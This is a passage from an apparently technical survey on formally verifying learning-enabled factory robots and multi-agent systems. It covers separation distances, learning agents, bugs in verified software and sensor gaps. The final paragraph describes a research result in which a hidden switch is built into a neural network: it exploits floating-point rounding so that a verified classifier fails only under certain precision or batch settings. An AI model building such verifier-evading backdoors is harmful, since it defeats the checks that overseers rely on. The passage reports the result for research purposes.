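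Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network. For example, "the arm never moves while a hand is in the station" is a clear requirement that does not mention pixels. A proof of it must still connect the hand to the camera image, which requires an assumption such as "the camera misses a hand in at most 0.1% of images" or "it locates a hand to within 2 centimetres". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends writing such limits into a contract between the perception software and the programs that use its results.

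This division of labour is sensible because the rest of the system can then have a real proof. But the error rate is a statistical estimate from test images, and it applies to conditions like those in the test. An average can also be misleading. A camera that takes 30 images per second and misses a hand in 0.1% of them might miss one image every 33 seconds, which is harmless if the arm needs several images before it moves. With the same error rate, it might instead miss the hand in every image of a certain kind of glove, which is dangerous even if the arm needs several images.

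### Robots controlled by large models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, one of the examples in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition and about 100,000 times as many as the docking controller that CORA could not verify.

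Even far better verifiers would not solve the specification problem, because the input set would have to contain every scene and every instruction, and the output set every acceptable way to carry out a request such as "clear the station". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* concludes that proving an entire model of this kind correct is the wrong goal, and recommends verifying the smaller, explicit parts around the model, such as the format of its outputs and the rules they must obey. The study in which GPT-5 planned robot assembly took this approach by checking each plan rather than GPT-5 itself.

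Timing is another weak point, because proofs about closed loops often assume that the controller acts at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds. Grover and colleagues explain that a model like OpenVLA must repeatedly read its huge set of weights from memory while it generates an action. On a robot's onboard computer, these reads compete with incoming sensor data and can cause delays that break control deadlines. A proof about the model's outputs would not help if the outputs arrived too late.

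Some newer robot designs divide the work between a large model that interprets the scene and a small network that controls the movements. Engineers could then try to prove that the small network keeps the robot's arm out of a forbidden area whatever commands the large model sends. This would be a useful safety result, but it would not show that the robot carries out those commands.

### When the weights change

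So far the network has stayed frozen. Learning during operation changes its weights, and a small change can be enough to invalidate a proof. Suppose the arm's correction is *kx* instead of 0.5*x*, where *k* is a learned weight. The distance from the target after each step is then

*x* − *kx* = (1 − *k*)*x*

The arm approaches its target for any *k* between 0 and 2. At *k* = 1.9 it overshoots, but the error still shrinks by 10% per step. If further learning raises *k* to 2.1, the error grows by 10% per step and the arm swings wider each time. The proof for *k* = 1.9 is still correct but doesn't cover the arm's new weight.

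Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either allow for future changes to the network or be repeated as the network learns. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, likewise calls training first and verifying afterwards "computationally brittle" when agents have to keep adapting. In his example, a delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse discovers a shortcut. Its internal model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has not seen the forklifts that use it. A proof based on that model would be wrong about the area the robot is about to enter.

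Freezing one agent's weights does not guarantee that a proof about it will still apply if the other agents keep learning. The proof relies on an environment model that describes how the others behave, and their new behaviour may fall outside that model.

### Two agents that learn from each other

Suppose a product agent decides how much work to send to a machine, and the machine's agent sets the price. Let *x* be the amount of work above the normal level and *y* the price above the normal level. To keep the example simple, suppose that the product agent tries to make

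*f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*

as small as possible, while the machine's agent tries to make it as large as possible. Both learn by gradient steps, which means that each moves its own number a little in the direction that improves its result fastest. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

new *x* = *x* − 0.1*y*
new *y* = *y* + 0.1*x*

These rules look reasonable. The product agent sends less work when the price is high, and the machine's agent raises the price when there is a lot of work. Each step improves the result for the agent that takes it, provided the other agent changes nothing. If the amount of work and the price both start at their normal levels, where *x* = *y* = 0, they stay there.

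If they start anywhere else, they move away from it. The squared distance from the normal level after one step is

(*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²)

because the mixed terms cancel. After 1,000 steps, the squared distance has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, so the distance itself has grown by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. On the way, work and price go through a full cycle of highs and lows about every 63 steps, and each cycle is 37% larger than the last. In a real hall the swings would eventually reach some limit, such as an idle machine or a full queue.

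The timing of the updates also matters. If the agents take turns, so that the machine's agent responds to the new *x* instead of the old one, the swings stop growing but never die out. This difference is emergent, like the overload on the two-machine line.

Larger groups of learners can behave in far more complicated ways. If each learner adjusts one number by gradient steps, suitable rewards can make the group follow any pattern of movement in which learner *i* changes its number *xᵢ* at a chosen rate *gᵢ*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*). To do this, we set learner *i*'s reward equal to the integral of *gᵢ* over *xᵢ*, with the other numbers held fixed. The slope of this reward with respect to *xᵢ* is *gᵢ*, so a learner that takes very small gradient steps changes *xᵢ* at the chosen rate.

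This includes the systems from the previous section in which a point moving through regions of three-dimensional space simulates a computer, and three learners are enough for that. Therefore, no algorithm can predict, for every set of rewards, whether a group of learners will ever reach a given combination of settings. This shows that a group of agents with simple learning rules can behave in complex ways, although, like the earlier undecidability results, it does not mean that any particular factory is unpredictable.

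### Limiting the updates or checking each one

Engineers can keep a proof valid by limiting what the agents may learn. For the single arm, they could prove that every *k* from 0.1 to 1.9 shrinks the error by at least 10% per step, and then block any update that would move *k* outside this range. The arm could then keep learning without a new proof. For larger networks, some verifiers, including the latest version of NNV (another tool in the competition), can already analyse a range of weights as well as a range of inputs.

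A similar restriction stabilises the two agents. Suppose each agent also moves 1% of the way back to the normal level at every step. The squared distance then changes by a factor of 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 per step, and after 1,000 steps the distance is less than 1% of its original size. It would also be enough for one agent to move back by 2% per step while the other kept its old rule. The disadvantage is that the agents adapt less well if the factory changes and the old normal level is no longer the best one, because they are still pulled towards it.

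Delgrange discusses a more general restriction called safe policy improvement. The agent keeps a set of environment models consistent with the data so far, and it accepts an update only if the new behaviour is at least as good as the old one in every model. In the warehouse, the robot would not switch to the shortcut while some plausible model still included forklifts there. Delgrange notes that these methods need a lot of data and do not yet scale to general environments. The guarantee is also relative to the old behaviour, so an agent that starts out unsafe can remain unsafe. And if other agents are learning, their behaviour may have changed since the data were collected, so the true environment may no longer be among the models.

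The alternative is to let the network learn freely but verify each new version before it goes into operation. This is feasible for small controllers. At CORA's speed, checking the robot that avoids an obstacle would take between two seconds and seven minutes, depending on its training. If the result is inconclusive, the factory has to keep the old version, even if the new one is safe and better.

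Image networks take much more computing time to verify. The hard competition benchmark's proposer tried to prove robustness for 10,000 photographs per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. For one network, 1,433 attempts ran out of time. On a single machine, those attempts alone would take more than 16 days, so repeating the check every night would require many machines running in parallel.

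When several agents learn at once, the others may change while one agent's check is running, so the result may be out of date before it arrives. The agents could take turns learning, with all but one frozen. If each check took seven minutes, a round of 50 agents would take almost six hours.

Contracts can shorten this considerably. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that a new version of one component does not require a new proof of the whole system if it fulfils the same contract. Suppose each agent's contract limits how much work it sends to a machine per hour, and the proof for the hall relies only on those limits. All 50 agents can then learn and be checked in parallel. Tighter limits make the proof for the hall easier but leave the agents less to learn, and engineers have to choose the limits before they know what the agents might discover.

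## Open environments: people, new machines and unforeseen events

An environment is open if engineers cannot list all of its events, participants and inputs in advance. Chess has more positions than anyone could examine, but it is not open, because the rules fix the players and the moves they can make. A factory hall is open because, for example, a contractor can walk in with a ladder even though the environment model contains only employees and forklifts.

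A production hall can be open in several ways:

- Some events are on nobody's list, such as a burst pipe that makes the floor too slippery for a driverless vehicle to brake.
- Participants come and go. Temporary workers, hired machines and a new supplier's software agents may all join a hall that engineers verified without them.
- Inputs leave the range that engineers designed for, as when a part arrives twice as heavy as any in the specification.
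- People and attackers respond to the system. A worker who notices that the robot always stops for her may start taking shortcuts across its path.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) states in ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot cells, that the standard cannot list every significant hazard because robot applications vary so widely. But the standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people allowed in are working adults. Openness is therefore a matter of degree, and site rules can reduce it.

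Attackers need separate treatment because they don't act at random. Suppose two sensors watch a station, and each is out of order for one hour in every thousand. If they fail independently, both are out of order for only one hour in a million. An intruder who wants to blind the station will disable both at once, so that figure is useless for predicting attacks. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of the robot standard in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) and found that the new edition requires a cyber threat assessment and measures against unauthorised access to the controls, neither of which the old one mentioned.

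### The dilemma of environment models

If an environment model allows a person to appear beside the robot at any moment, only a robot that never moves can be proved never to hit anyone. Assuming that everyone stays behind a yellow line makes the proof easy, even for a robot running at full speed. However, the proof then doesn't cover a person stepping over the line, which is the main reason for wanting a proof.

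Engineers usually settle for something in between:

| Compromise | Example for a robot cell | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded disturbance | A person approaches at 1.6 metres per second at most | Someone who runs |
| Declared operating domain | Only trained adults enter, and the hall stays between 5 and 40 °C | A school visit, or a heatwave |
| Probabilistic model | The scanner misses a person in at most one scan in 10,000 | Clothing or dust unlike anything in the test data |
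| Fault and attack model | At most one sensor fails at a time, and an intruder can send messages but cannot open the PLC's cabinet | A power surge that destroys two sensors, or an employee with a key |

Each compromise replaces the open environment with a closed one and adds an assumption that somebody has to keep true or at least check. Standards do this too. Hartmann and colleagues note that the part of the standard for robot manufacturers now excludes places such as nuclear facilities and explosive atmospheres. That part also widens the model by covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. This is a sensible middle course, but what counts as foreseeable depends on what the people listing the misuses can imagine.

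### How far away is far enough?

The separation distance between a person and a robot shows how much can depend on one such statement. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops when somebody gets too close. The measurements come from observer systems outside the robot, as Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain. ISO published formulas for the minimum distance in a technical specification in 2016, and according to Hartmann and colleagues the 2025 standard moved them into a binding annex. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the calculation in one line, which with the margins combined is

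*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *D* + *M*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *T*ᵣ the time before the robot reacts, *T*ₛ the time it needs to stop, and *D* the distance it covers while stopping. The margin *M* allows for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts after 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds to stop.

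| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot moves while braking | 1 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Margins | | 0.10 m |
| Total | | 0.99 m |

If the robot begins stopping when the person is 0.99 metres away, it will be stationary before she can touch it. The formula guarantees only this, since she can still walk into the robot after it has stopped.

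If she is jogging at 2.5 metres per second, her contribution rises to 1 metre and the required distance to 1.35 metres. If the cell still uses 0.99 metres, she reaches the robot about 0.3 seconds after she is detected, while the robot is still moving at roughly a third of a metre per second. Even with exact measurements, which would leave the whole margin spare, 0.99 metres would be enough only for speeds up to 1.85 metres per second.

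The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the person's speed, which accounts for almost two thirds of the distance and is the only major term that engineers cannot measure on the machine before production starts. The formula also quantifies the dilemma of environment models. Protecting a sprinter running at 10 metres per second would require a distance of 4.35 metres, and if the model set no limit on speed, no distance would be enough.

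Sources assume different maximum speeds for people. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a related standard, ISO 13855, which fixes 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0, the cell above would need 1.15 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 metres per second because of the size of the working space. Its robot reacts and stops within 0.23 seconds, so assuming 0.8 instead of 1.6 takes 18 centimetres off the required distance. That may be reasonable for a small cell, but the claim then depends on nobody moving faster than 0.8 metres per second.

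Engineers can rely less on people's behaviour by making the robot stop faster. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the person's movement accounts for 0.85 metres of the 1.17-metre separation distance, because the robot takes about half a second to react and stop. In an example from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, the robot takes only 0.104 seconds, and the distance is 0.236 metres before allowances for sensing the person. A jogger would add 9 centimetres to that distance, compared with 36 centimetres in the cell above.

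### Predicting what a person will do

A fixed speed limit is simple but wastes time, because the robot has to behave as if everyone nearby were walking straight at it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller meant to recover that time. The controller uses a camera to track 18 points on a person's body, including each point's acceleration, and predicts how close the robot would come to the person if it began an emergency stop now.

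The control barrier function in the title is that predicted distance minus a required margin, and the controller must keep the result at zero or above. It searches 500 times per second for a motion that is close to the planned one and satisfies this condition. If there is none, it brakes as hard as it can.

In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, a robot completed 41 laps of its task with a standard monitor and 994 with one version of the new controller. With that version, the robot tended to stray from its path. A second version, which can also slow the robot along the path, reduced the average path error by 63% in a simulated trial and by about half on a real UR10e industrial arm.

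The prediction relies on a more delicate assumption, that a person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. Parma and colleagues rely on the margin of 0.25 metres to absorb any deviation. With their settings, a robot approaching at 1 metre per second takes up to 0.55 seconds to react and stop. Suppose a person is standing still, so the controller predicts that she will stay there, but she accelerates evenly to 1.6 metres per second in that time. She covers 0.44 metres, well over the margin, and could touch the robot before it stops. A monitor that assumed the standard's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second from the start would have covered this case.

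Parma and colleagues compared the controllers using the same recording of human movement. This makes the comparison fair, but the recorded person cannot react to the robot. Real workers may move differently around a robot that swerves than around one that stops.

Engineers can also set protective zones from past behaviour. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a camera system that tracks where people go in a cell and turns their positions into heatmaps. The system uses these to propose a new safety configuration, which engineers can compare with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space. The robot stops when someone enters an inner field, and in a surrounding warning field its speed rises steadily with the person's distance. The heatmaps show how people moved under the old configuration. Once the fields shrink, someone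 who used to walk around them may take a shorter route, so engineers need to repeat the recordings after the change.

A very cautious environment model might also encourage workers to act in ways that the model leaves out. In the simulations, the robot with the standard monitor ran at an average of 15% of its planned speed. Workers who have to meet a target alongside such a robot have a motive to cover a sensor or find a way around it. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations.

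### A worker who appears only on schedule

Parma and colleagues model a person as a moving body, whereas Massouh, Danielsson and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and reconfigurable manufacturing*, model a person as a co-worker with a schedule. Massouh and colleagues study Plug & Produce, in which a company can add or remove machines with very little programming, and agents then negotiate who does what. Conventional risk assessment is difficult here because engineers have to repeat it after every reconfiguration and cover every way the agents might distribute the work. It often leads to very restrictive safety rules.

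Their alternative gives the agents the information they need to avoid dangerous combinations. Every skill, such as "load", has an operating space and a list of hazards. Each hazard has a risk level and names the type of skill whose performer it endangers. When a part needs a skill, its agent proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the cheapest available plan and look up the hazards of each skill in it.
2. For each high-risk hazard, find all other skills whose operating spaces overlap with this one.
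3. Select those that the hazard endangers.
4. Book the endangered skills along with the one the part needs, so that no other part can request them at the same time.

For example, if a robot is about to load a part, the agent also books the operator's skill in the same area. The operator can still work elsewhere.

Massouh and colleagues tested the method on a scenario in which an operator prepares each part, a robot loads it and a machine processes it. In one configuration the machine is dangerous to the operator, and in the other a safer machine replaces it, which required no rewriting of the safety logic. The model has 200 states, which matches two parts with five stages each and three resources that are either free or booked (5² × 2³). Model checking with NuSMV showed that the agents' rules allow only 16 of these states with the dangerous machine and 20 with the safer one. In none of the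 allowed states is the operator working beside a hazardous robot or machine. The four extra states arise because the operator can prepare the next part while the safer machine is running.

However, the safety requirement printed in the paper has a flaw. For the safer machine, it forbids only a state in which part 1 is with the robot and part 2 with the operator *and*, at the same time, part 2 is with the robot and part 1 with the operator. No part can be in two stages at once, so every schedule satisfies this requirement, including dangerous ones. The two conditions should have been joined by "or". The list of reachable states still supports the result, but satisfying the printed formula would not show that the machine is safe.

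The modelled operator works only when a part has booked the "prepare" skill, and never enters the robot's space unexpectedly. In the scenario, sensors watch for unplanned entry and trigger a safety stop, but the proof does not cover this mechanism. It covers whether the schedule ever sends a person into danger. Protecting someone who enters unexpectedly depends on the sensors and on a separation distance like the one above. The evaluation took place in the model checker, not in a physical cell.

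*Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Systems with Uncertainty for Industry 4.0 Applications* (Xin, 2025), a University of Glasgow thesis, addresses sensors whose reliability changes during production, which are a different source of openness. Xin's software compares each sensor's readings with a profile of its normal behaviour and gives the sensor a confidence score. A probabilistic model checker uses the scores to calculate the chance that the whole system fails.

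Suppose a painting process fails if either of two robots has a wrong position reading, and each robot's sensor is right 98% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If one sensor drifts and is right only 90% of the time, the chance rises to about 12%, and the plant manager can schedule a repair.

Xin applied the approach to an industrial turn-mill machine, a passenger lift and a painting process with two robots. The thesis reports that including the confidence scores makes failure predictions more accurate. The study is closer to real equipment than the Plug & Produce scenario, with sensors on the main components of the turn-mill machine. But the uncertainty it represents comes from sensors and decision-making algorithms, so a person who does something unexpected would need a separate model.

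### When a new machine or product arrives

A proof covers every behaviour of the model, and a new machine adds behaviours that the model didn't have. Suppose a company adds a third arm, C, to the cell where arms A and B reserve a shared station before entering it. If C enters whenever its own sensor shows the station empty, A and B are still never in the station together, but either of them can be there at the same time as C.

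The same arm is harmless if it also has to take the reservation, because the proof for that design covers any number of arms. Every arm's contract is to enter only with the reservation.

New products can be just as disruptive, although they are easier to overlook. Suppose the robot from the separation example starts to carry a heavier part and now takes 0.4 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. It also travels 0.20 metres while braking instead of 0.15. The required distance is then

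1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.20 metres

The old setting of 0.99 metres is no longer safe, although the robot, its program and the scanner are unchanged. A contract can prevent this as well. If the robot's supplier promises that it stops within 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres whatever it is carrying, the controller has to slow the robot down for heavy parts. A speed of 0.75 metres per second would be low enough. The calculation for the cell then stays valid, but the cycle is slower with the heavier part.

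The 2025 ISO standard reflects this dependence on the whole arrangement by now applying its requirements to the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the list of tasks that a risk assessment must consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application and software integration.

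Some new machines break the basic, unwritten assumption that a machine stays where it is. Engineers traditionally place a light curtain, a row of beams that stops a machine when someone interrupts them, at a distance calculated from the person's speed and the machine's stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid can walk towards the curtain, so its speed adds to the person's.

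If a humanoid approaching at half a metre per second takes 0.8 seconds to stop, it covers 0.4 metres in that time and a person covers another 1.28. The stopping time is uncertain because it depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride. The study limits the robot's route and speed, and describes the resulting distance as a worst-case bound based on measurements, not a certified separation.

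Contracts can keep a proof valid when a component is added, under certain conditions. The proof for the hall must rely only on each component's contract, and the new component must fulfil a contract of the same kind. All components together must also stay within shared limits. If each vehicle sends at most 10 messages per second and the network can carry 500, the proof covers up to 50 vehicles.

Finally, the contracts must cover every interaction that matters, which is the hardest condition to meet in an open environment. A new laser welder may meet every contract term on space, speed and network traffic and still dazzle the scanner that detects people. Massouh and colleagues make a similar point about Plug & Produce, where some hazards can emerge only when several components are configured together.

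Models can follow the same division. Xin gives each painting robot a "child model" with an interface and combines these into a model of the whole process, partly because a driverless vehicle may join production while it is running, which existing model-checking tools handle poorly. A modular model makes it easier to add the vehicle, but somebody still has to supply a correct model of it.

### A population that keeps changing

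Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, has written about what happens when such additions never stop. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) focus on telecommunication networks run by software agents, but include smart production systems among the applications of autonomous systems. They identify two main problems: designing an agent that can pursue its goals in an unpredictable environment, and validating a system with an arbitrary and changing number of interacting agents. They call the problems comparable in importance and don't rank them by difficulty, but their account suggests several reasons why solving the first does not solve the second.

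Engineers testing a single agent know what they are testing, but a changing population has no fixed list of components, because the system may create or delete agents and change how they are connected. If any combination of 20 agents can be present in a hall, there are just over a million possible populations (2²⁰). Testing each for one minute would take two years and would cover only a tiny part of what each population can do. The agents also meet at different times and places, and their individual goals may conflict with one another or with the goals set for the hall. A test that one agent passes in fixed surroundings may be of little use once its neighbours change.

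Sifakis and colleagues conclude that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to assess the overall trustworthiness of such a system, but they are not optimistic about current methods. Engineers normally use coverage criteria, such as having run every line of a program, to decide when they have tested enough, and they derive these criteria from a model of the system. Autonomous systems do not yet have suitable models or criteria for success.

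Their conclusion is plausible for trustworthiness as a whole, which includes performance and many requirements that nobody has formalised, but it would be too pessimistic if applied to individual properties. Sifakis and colleagues themselves describe an architecture as a coordination mechanism that can guarantee certain global properties by construction. The reservation at the assembly station does this on a small scale, no matter how often arms join or leave the cell.

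## Where verified systems and real operation came apart

The reservation at the assembly station keeps the arms apart only while the computer that stores it correctly records which arm holds it. If that computer breaks down, the station stops, so a plant may prefer to keep copies of the record on several computers. The computers then need a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages that keeps the copies in agreement even when a computer crashes or a message arrives late. Such protocols are a natural target for formal verification because programmers often get them wrong.

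Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that implement protocols of this kind and come with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking for bugs there.

| Program | What users expect of it | Lines of code | Bugs in interface code | Bugs in specifications | Bugs in proof tools |
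|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | The copies behave like a single server | 34,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | The copies behave like a single server | 54,000 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Nobody sees an effect without its cause | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

### Crashes, repeated messages and full memory

A verified program relies on the operating system to read a disk or send a message, and it calls the operating system through a layer of interface code, usually a few hundred lines long. The proof assumes that this layer behaves in a certain way, but in Verdi and Chapar it often behaved differently.

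Verdi's servers store a snapshot of their data after every 1,000 events and log later events so they can recover after a crash. But the interface code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one. A crash between the two steps destroyed the data.

Another bug occurred during restart. If the operating system temporarily failed to open the snapshot, for instance because too many files were open, the server continued as if no snapshot had ever existed. In one test, servers gave answers that ignored everything that had happened before the crash. A server with this fault could report the assembly station as free while arm A was still inside, which is the failure of the starting-state assumption described for the two-arm cell.

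Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates to one another by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If a record changed from "free" to "taken" and a duplicate of the earlier "free" message then arrived, the server applied it again and changed the record back to "free". If a message was lost, the receiving server never got that update and could hold back later ones that depended on it.

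One bug was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server built a list of everything it had missed, ran out of stack memory and crashed. The next server to take the lead would have to build the same list, so a single slow server could crash all the others in turn. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

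None of these bugs shows an error in the proofs. Nine of the 11 bugs in this group made servers crash or hang, and neither Verdi nor Chapar had aimed to prove liveness. A crashed server gives no wrong answers, so a crash alone violates no safety property. But the proofs did not cover whether the service keeps running, which is why people copy data to several servers.

### Empty checks and a verifier that accepted anything

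The specification bugs are harder to notice because nothing crashes. IronFleet's program recognises repeated requests and carries out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. In a factory, a repeated order for one part could then produce two.

IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They knew that their specification of correct behaviour left out repeated requests, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. The original program was unaffected because it did contain the protection. Still, a customer who relied on the word "verified" would probably have assumed that the proof covered that protection.

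Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake. An example program uploads a photo and then a post about it, and a check was supposed to confirm that anyone who can see the post can also see the photo. The check instead tested whether the post existed, at a point the program reaches only if it does, so it could never fail. The safety requirement for the Plug & Produce scenario, as printed, could not fail either, because every schedule satisfied it.

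The worst combination of bugs was in IronFleet's tools. The package contained a 64-bit prover but 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. A separate program was supposed to read the output and report any problem, but it stopped after a first message that listed no errors and missed the second, which reported the crash. The tools therefore accepted every program, including one that asserted that "false" was true. A developer would have seen no warning, and the build took about as long as usual.

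In this situation, the tools reported a proof that did not exist. All the critical tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in supporting programs and error handling, not in the prover's logic.

This fits the advice in *What the Proofs Assume*, where the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel list the conditions behind their proofs. They use a prover with a small trusted core, whose results a separate program can check, and they advise anyone who doubts the proofs to worry first about the assumptions on hardware and low-level code. The bugs in IronFleet suggest also giving the tools a false claim now and then, as a simple precaution, to make sure they reject it.

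### What the proofs had prevented

To see what verification had achieved, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bug reports from one year for four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve of the reports concerned protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But the proofs covered the protocols, and eight months of searching found no protocol bugs in the verified systems.

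They argue convincingly that a verified component fails only if its developers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and another in the specification or the tools that causes the verifier to overlook the first. In ordinary software, the mistake in the code is enough to cause a failure.

An earlier study they cite found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof. They also concluded that verification reduces bugs but does not replace testing.

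The remaining bugs were also fairly easy to find once somebody knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt disk writes and produce false system errors, among other things. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They concentrate on the interface code, the specifications and the tools, so they take much less work than testing the whole system. An engineer could test the messages between a PLC and its robots in the same way, if somebody has written down what the proof assumes about those messages.

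### Missing laser readings in a corridor

Sensors are a more difficult interface because their input comes from the physical world. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural networks that steer a small racing car, then drove the car through a real corridor. The car measures its distance to the walls with lidar, which times the reflections of laser rays. The networks used 21 such distances to set the steering angle, while the car's motor setting stayed constant.

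The property to be verified was that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall. The proof covered seven seconds, long enough for the car to reach its top speed of about 2.4 metres per second and take a right-angled turn. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre range across the corridor. The researchers divided this range into thin slices and verified them one at a time.

They trained 12 networks, six with each of two learning algorithms called DDPG and TD3. Seven passed verification. For four others the tool had not finished after ten hours, and for one it crashed. The researchers then drove each network ten times in a corridor of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without the covers. Adding up their results gives the following numbers of runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

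| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 1 not verified, trained with TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 not verified, trained with DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The two verified DDPG networks crashed in 18 of 20 runs in the uncovered corridor. In the model, every ray returns the distance to the first wall in its path. But a ray that hit a shiny surface at an angle could bounce away, and the sensor then detected no wall in that direction. The results in the table do not contradict the proofs, because the proofs were about a corridor where this never happens.

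With the surfaces covered, verified networks completed 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others completed 45 of 50 (90%). The model was evidently quite accurate without reflections, but passing verification made almost no difference. Ivanov and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in these conditions. The similar completion rates are less surprising given that the tool never found the other five networks unsafe, but only failed to finish verifying them.

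In the uncovered corridor, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of success than the proof. TD3 networks completed 54 of 60 runs and DDPG networks 22 of 60. There was some warning of this during verification, when the tool could verify the TD3 networks in slices 5 millimetres wide but needed 2-millimetre slices for the two DDPG networks. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for narrower slices as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. With only seven verified networks, this is no more than a hint, but engineers could record such difficulties alongside a successful verification result.

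After the crashes, the researchers removed five rays near the turn in their simulator and got similar behaviour. One of the verified DDPG networks, which had hit the wall in all ten real runs, drove safely in 24% of simulated runs, and two of the TD3 networks did so in 75% and 83%. The researchers could correct the model once they knew rays were missing, but they could not train a network that coped without them.

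The experiment is several years old, and its tool could handle only about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 rays. Verifiers have since improved greatly, but a faster one would have proved the same property about the same idealised walls. Later work on this type of car changed the model instead. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds a random error to every ray, which brings the model closer to a real sensor, although a small error around the true distance does not represent a wall that vanishes from the readings. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the reflections as adversarial noise, which is closer to what happened in the corridor.

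The same problem could easily arise in a production hall, where vehicles with laser scanners pass metal racks and polished machine parts. A false gap in a scanned wall is also hard to recognise, because a real door would look the same.

### The same network on different computers

Even with a perfect sensor, a computer running a neural network does not calculate exactly what the verifier analysed. Verifiers usually assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can store is 16,777,218.

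Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a program adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it again, the result is 512. If it starts with 16,777,216, adds the ones individually and then subtracts 16,777,216, the result is 0, because rounding discards each added 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many images the program handles at once. It can even vary from run to run.

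Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to build a hidden switch into a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy. They added a few units that compute a sum like the one above, and the network gives wrong answers when the result indicates a certain precision or order of addition. One version kept its 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but fell to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch software library, kept its accuracy when it received images in groups of ten but fell to 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

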